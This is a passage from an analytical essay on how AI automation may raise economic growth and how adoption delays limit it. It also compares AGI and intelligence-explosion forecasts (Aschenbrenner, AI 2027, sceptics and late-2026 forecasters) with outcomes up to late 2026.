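| Share of work left to people | AI makes the rest 10 times as productive | AI makes the rest free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

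The fivefold gain requires everyone whose tasks AI takes over to move into the remaining fifth of the work. If 80 of every 100 workers lose their tasks and none of them can do the other jobs, the remaining 20 produce as much as before. Retraining accountants as nurses or electricians takes years, so most of the gain could come long after the technology is ready.

The size of the remaining share matters a great deal, but economists know little about it. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that the published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now, which don't measure the minimum that people have to do. A lawyer may spend a third of the week in meetings, but that doesn't mean a third of legal work requires meetings between people.

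Real economies are less rigid than this. Jones and Tonetti base their model on the history of automation and allow tasks to replace one another to some extent, but not easily. They find that growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but very slowly, because the tasks that people still do (the "weak links") hold back the rest. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

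The weak links are a serious objection to forecasts of explosive growth, but the projected dates are less reliable because they depend on the past pace of automation. Windows on Theory reports that the share of tasks machines perform has grown slowly and steadily for about 80 years. If AI instead halved the remaining human share every year or two, the weak links would disappear much sooner. That pace has no historical precedent, but no earlier machine could attempt tasks as different as architecture and accounting.

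### Bottlenecks and other work

Whether the last fifth limits growth also depends on what kind of work it is. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides all work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Restrepo's likely examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can grow indefinitely without expanding supplementary work, which may include hospitality, the arts and customer support, though people may regret not having more of it.

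Restrepo then assumes that compute keeps growing and that AGI arrives, meaning that computers could do any kind of work given enough compute, including physical work by controlling machines. Under these assumptions, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. Output then grows as fast as compute, even if people keep some supplementary work to themselves. The fivefold ceiling therefore applies only while some bottleneck work still depends on people.

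Wages don't fall to zero in this economy. If the compute needed to replace an hour of a plumber's work could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods, the plumber can earn up to $40 an hour. But pay can't rise above that limit however rich the economy becomes, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo finds that average wages would still be higher than before AGI.

Applications that do 80% of the work could raise output fivefold. Spread over fifty years, that is an extra 3.3% of growth a year, which would count as transformative by most standards. Growth without a ceiling would require automating every bottleneck, including the physical ones, because any one that remained would limit output. In principle, engineers could do this by building a separate system for each bottleneck, as Drexler imagined, without any of them being an AGI.

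### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the gain from AI will come from automating ordinary work, not from automating research, as people who expect transformation through scaling often assume. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Company-funded research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and publicly funded research about the same, which together make up about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from workers having more equipment, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning through practice.

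American employers also spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. If AI can do both, the larger market offers more value. Erdil and Barnett add that research will be difficult to automate fully. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

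This is good evidence about where AI companies will find customers. It is weaker evidence about long-run growth, because the accounting attributes to equipment gains that depend on earlier research. When a company buys a thousand computers, this counts as added equipment, though without decades of research the company could only have bought typewriters. Past shares are also a poor guide to what would happen if the amount of research rose a thousandfold. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating R&D, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

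Erdil and Barnett also expected automation to spread through ordinary jobs before it took over research. AI research, at least, is being automated sooner than they expected. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's own research and development, while AI led that much of the work at hardly any ordinary firm. Medicine may still follow the order they predicted, because medical research, unlike AI research, needs physical materials such as tissue samples.

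### Effects on the economy so far

Hong and colleagues observed in October 2026 that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute much of the gap to the benchmarks. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people and include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. Software firms adopted language models early, but when Infante wrote, even they had seen no huge change in employment or productivity.

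In the first growth calculation, if AI saved 30% on tasks worth 1% of output, productivity would rise by 0.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. So firms may already be saving a good deal on a few tasks, such as programming, without much effect on the national figures. But a change as large as the industrial revolution would show up in GDP, as Windows on Theory argues.

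Announced layoffs are only a rough guide to AI's effect on jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the American labour force. The count misses cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so, and it includes any that they blamed on AI but would have made anyway. It also leaves out workers firms never hired because AI had reduced the work.

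### How quickly firms can adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the effects to be modest at this stage. They point out that even during the industrial revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and that it was remarkable because it continued for decades. Steam power needed other inventions and suitable institutions before it could transform the economy. If the invention alone had been enough, they write, the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution. They also argue that existing laws and institutions already hold back simple kinds of growth, such as building more public infrastructure, and that a faster technology won't remove those obstacles.

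The usual reply is that AI, unlike steam or electricity, can do some of the work of adoption. An agent can write the software that connects the wholesaler's old accounting program to a new one. It can interview the clerk, write down the rule about the December deliveries and train the staff. Customers can often switch to a better model in an afternoon, whereas a factory that changed from steam to electric motors had to rearrange its whole floor. New firms can also use agents from the start, with no old program to connect and no staff to retrain. If their costs are much lower, they can take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

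If AI speeds up only some parts of its own adoption, the other parts limit how much time it can save. Suppose that adopting AI in some industry would take ten years: four to connect systems and write down how the work is done, two to reorganise jobs, and four for regulators, insurers and customers to see enough evidence. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and the second twice as fast, the total falls to 5.4 years. Even if AI made the first two parts instant, adoption would still take four years unless regulators, insurers and customers accepted less evidence.

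How much this limits AI depends on the industry. A software company can test an agent's work in minutes and reverse a bad change. A hospital has to follow patients for months or years to see the results, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait. The case for decades of delay is therefore much stronger for medicine than for programming. Office work such as the wholesaler's lies in between, since most of its errors cost money and a company can insure against them once it knows how often they happen.

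## Which comes first: forecasts and their record

If adoption takes years, AI could automate its own research while most offices still work much as they did in 2025. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes this path and its opposite. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. In a "turbocharged economy", AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many industries. Research speeds up but still needs people. Society gets years of practice with roughly human-level agents, and the intelligence explosion comes later.

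Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture. Technologies rarely leap far ahead, so systems weaker than AGI should change a great deal before AGI arrives. Adoption can also be faster than people expect. Smartphones and automated translation went from niche to commonplace in less than a decade. Even an advocate of hypertext misjudged its adoption, writing in 1991 that reaching as many people as television would take "a long time, perhaps never".

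The two paths should look different well before either is complete:

| What to look at | Intelligence explosion first | Economy first | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI takes over work | In AI laboratories, long before other firms | In many industries at roughly the same time | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August; ordinary firms were far behind |
| Output per worker | Grows at its usual rate until AI research runs itself | Grows unusually fast for years beforehand | No clear change in national figures |
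| Research outside AI | Changes little until the explosion | Speeds up in most fields, with people still involved | A dramatic change in mathematics, much less clear elsewhere |

The first two rows look more like the silent path, and the third looks partly like the other path. AI companies' revenue is a poor way to tell the two apart, because on both paths laboratories need customers' money to fund scaling.

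### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast for scaling in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's or engineer's job by 2027. The forecast can't be judged until the end of 2027, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests it hadn't come true by October 2026.

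The forecast behind it is easier to check. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold (five orders of magnitude) between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a range of three to six orders of magnitude. He expected two or perhaps three of these to come from physical compute and about two from better algorithms.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier Claude model took just under 10^26, almost five times as much. If algorithms improved sixfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, they contributed another factor of about 720, for a combined gain of about 3,600, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. That roughly matches Aschenbrenner's best guess, which would have reached 3.9 by then if spread evenly over the period, but algorithms supplied more of the gain than he expected and larger training runs less. With the older estimate of threefold a year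 for algorithms, the total is only 2.5. Grok 4 used about 25 times GPT-4's compute, which is closer to his trend, but it didn't stay at the frontier for long.

Aschenbrenner's forecast, the leading one for scaling, relied on "unhobbling" as well as larger training runs. Unhobbling means removing limits that may keep a model from using abilities it already has, such as having to answer at once or lacking tools or information about the user's company. He cited METR's tests of GPT-4 on agent tasks, where the base model scored 5%, the released version 20%, and a version with further training, tools and a better harness nearly 40%. Unhobbling is partly RL and run-time compute, but the tools and the harness are application engineering.

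Aschenbrenner expected three kinds of unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like coworkers by 2027. Models would think for much longer, operate a computer as people do, and learn about an employer as a new recruit does. The first came true within months, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The second has largely come true, since agents now work in dozens of professional programs. The third has only partly come true, because harnesses can store and reload notes but models still don't learn a job as they do it. His "drop-in remote worker" doesn't seem to have arrived either, since Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for an employee.

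He also argued that weaker models need a lot of tedious integration work, whereas a drop-in worker would need little. Companies might therefore still be integrating the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic gains would then come in a sudden jump, which he called a "sonic boom". This forecast is still unresolved, but it is one of the few that directly contradict the application route.

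Two of his other forecasts did worse. He expected open models to struggle much more to compete, but a reader commenting on *How did Leo do?* (2026) put them only three to six months behind the frontier. The review, whose analysis Claude wrote, identifies revenue as his clearest miss. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but in March the most generous count was $60 billion. His forecast was probably only months early, since thezvi reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $67 billion a year.

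### The numbers in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. The scenario contains enough numbers to check:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
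|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest training run, around the start of 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, 2026 | $55 billion | About $67 billion by the third quarter |

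The forecast for training compute was off by a factor of eight, but the predicted revenue still came. Aschenbrenner's forecast shows the same pattern, which suggests that both forecasts relied too much on the size of training runs.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 numerical forecasts concerned compute. A plain average gives 75%. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

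For a story about self-improvement, how much AI speeds up AI research matters much more than the other measures. The blog Second Thoughts still quoted it at only 17% of the predicted value. Nine months after the first grading, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it five months ahead of the scenario.

The reversal came from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario's own figure for the end of 2026 is 1.9, but it covers only algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of progress. If AI speeds up algorithmic research by a factor m and leaves the growth of compute alone, overall progress goes

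$\frac{1+m}{2}$

times as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7 therefore requires m to be 2.4, well above 1.9. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up at Anthropic were only 1.3. Even if AI caused all of that, m would be 1.6, and the scenario would be ahead of reality again. The most important forecast in *AI 2027* is therefore on track or better only if METR's central estimate is about right, and if one company's results on well-specified tasks are the right comparison.

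The descriptive claims in *AI 2027* vary in how much they predict. Its claim for late 2026 that "AI has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones" was almost certain to come true. Its forecast that the stock market would rise 30% during 2026 is specific enough to test, but only once the year ends. Some events came early. The *AI 2027 Tracker* cites Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before AI reaches that level of hacking skill in the scenario.

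In April 2026 the tracker rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if those 22 are counted and 87% if they are left out, so supporters and critics can quote very different figures.

### Forecasts from the sceptics

In *AI scaling myths*, a 2024 post on their blog AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". If "alone" means pretraining only, nothing has contradicted them. But laboratories have since added RL, long reasoning and harnesses to everything they build, so probably nobody will ever test the claim in that form. They also wrote that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or might already be at the limit, a forecast compatible with almost any outcome.

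Their more specific claims can be marked:

- **Smaller models.** They argued that bigger models looked like a poor business decision, and that scaling could stop abruptly for commercial reasons, as the growth of processor clock speeds did in the 2000s. This was a good description of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI chose to build GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. It looks worse since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026.
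- **Synthetic data.** They doubted that developers were using it, or could use it, to increase the volume of training data. Alibaba's use of vast amounts of artificial mathematics and code for Qwen3 counts against them.
- **Self-play.** They expected the method by which AlphaZero improved to work in a few areas, possibly including programming, and not in most. RL has indeed helped most where a computer can check the answer, so this one has held up fairly well.
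- **Adoption.** They wrote that "capability is no longer the barrier to adoption". This failed for much paid work. More than a year later, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and better models probably explain most of the rise since then.

Thane Ruthenis made riskier forecasts in *A Bear Case*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expected each new GPT to be a smaller improvement than the last, with GPT-6 bringing benchmark gains but "nothing paradigm-shifting". This was wrong about OpenAI's models. It is still mostly untested as a forecast about pretraining, because Ruthenis imagined a GPT-6 with about 10,000 times the compute, and nobody is known to have trained such a model.

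Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI producing innovations by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 refute that. His claim that RL "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" is harder to score. METR found its clearest evidence of acceleration on easily verified tasks, but models also improved at architecture and animation projects that humans have to judge. His prediction that the current approach won't lead to AGI is still open, and he allowed until the 2030s for it.

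Ruthenis didn't expect longer reasoning to lead to "math being solved", but to his credit, he wrote that if it happened, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Mathematics isn't solved, but the wave of AI proofs in 2026 is far closer to that outcome than to what he expected. By his own standard, his remaining predictions should now carry much less weight.

### What the application camp expected

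Supporters of applications have published fewer dated forecasts, so their record is harder to judge and easier to defend. They did make some in 2023, when their case took shape, but the periods those forecasts cover have not yet begun. They expected large effects from existing or nearly existing models within five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033. They expected near-complete automation of research, and of the ability to form and carry out plans, in about five to fifteen years, between 2028 and 2038.

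The 2023 case was right about methods, as developers combined harnesses with further training and usually had people check the output at first. It was only partly right about the order of jobs. It listed expert advice and management ahead of software development, which it included only as a "perhaps", but software became the first large market for agents because it is easy to tell whether code works, a reason the case itself gave. There is much less sign of AI running whole departments.

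That case also included a long period in which teams of people and AI would do research together before AI could do it alone. This has happened at Anthropic. But AI was supposed to have changed the world a great deal by then, spreading through advice, management and other services. So far the research has sped up first, which makes this the part of the forecast that has matched events least. The forecast hasn't failed, because full automation of research hasn't arrived and the economy could still change before it does.

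### The forecasts of late 2026

Current forecasts concern several different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Jack Clark | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely in 2027 than 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
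| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

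Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can typically do. His 65% estimate is provisional. Hassabis uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of exceptional people. One test he has proposed, which very few people would pass, is to train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later.

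Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI that a company would choose, working without people, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone covers only AI research, while their forecast for white-collar work requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Lifland and colleagues reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. That last result deserves the least trust because, before the study, even the most aggressive version of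 the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Either something very unlikely happened or the model is wrong. They looked for an error but couldn't settle on one.

Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, moved his date forward by a year. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he relied partly on TasteVal, a test of research taste with eight tasks from real AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost. The test covers designing experiments and reading results but not choosing which problem to work on, which may be the hardest part to automate.

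These dates also move a lot. FutureSearch studied *AI 2027* in 2025, and its forecasters thought the timeline was too fast. It observes that the scenario's writers drifted towards the slower view that year, then "snapped back" in early 2026. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 in August 2026 to 2027 in November. Such a large change in three months reflects evidence, but it should also make people wary of treating the new date as settled. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives somewhat less than even odds to such a system in 2027. He thinks much of the movement comes from people catching up with things they should have noticed earlier, and that some are now overreacting.

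### Why the dates differ

Different definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement. Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts differ by a year or two, and their different standards, a typical person for Legg and Einstein for Hassabis, are enough to explain the gap. Legg's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 could also both be right, because an AI could do what most people can do at a desk by 2027 and still be unable to rewire a house or run a steelworks until 2040.

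The more directly comparable forecasts show a real disagreement about research speed. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028. Erdil gives about 20% to something similar, with an extra year allowed. His figure counts only cases caused by an intelligence explosion, so his total might be a little higher. The probabilities differ by a factor of roughly two or three, which is large but much less dramatic than the difference between 2027 and 2040. The forecasters disagree mostly about whether faster AI research will run short of compute and real-world data. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away, but he has since moved most of the way to the faster view.

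Adoption could account for most of the remaining years. Readers of Astral Codex Ten worked through a forecast that separated AI's capability from its adoption. It gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027. After including the forecaster's odds for the delay before companies used it, they put the chance that AI would have replaced half of those jobs by 2030 at about 6%. That implies a 25% chance of adoption within about three years if the technology arrived on time.

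In the earlier illustration, adoption took ten years without AI's help and 5.4 years with it. If AGI arrives in 2028, the economy would be transformed between 2033 and 2038. The later date is two years before Erdil's median, so someone who agrees with Lifland about research and with Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption would forecast a transformed economy at nearly the same time as Erdil.

They would disagree about the order, however. If companies began adopting the models of late 2026 immediately, adoption would last until sometime between 2032 and 2036, assuming the same adoption times. Applications built on those models can transform the economy first only if AI research still needs people by then, or if adoption goes much faster than in the illustration. Erdil's forecast leaves plenty of time for applications to come first. On Patel's dates, AI takes over its own research several years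 too soon for that, and on Lifland's it does so even earlier.
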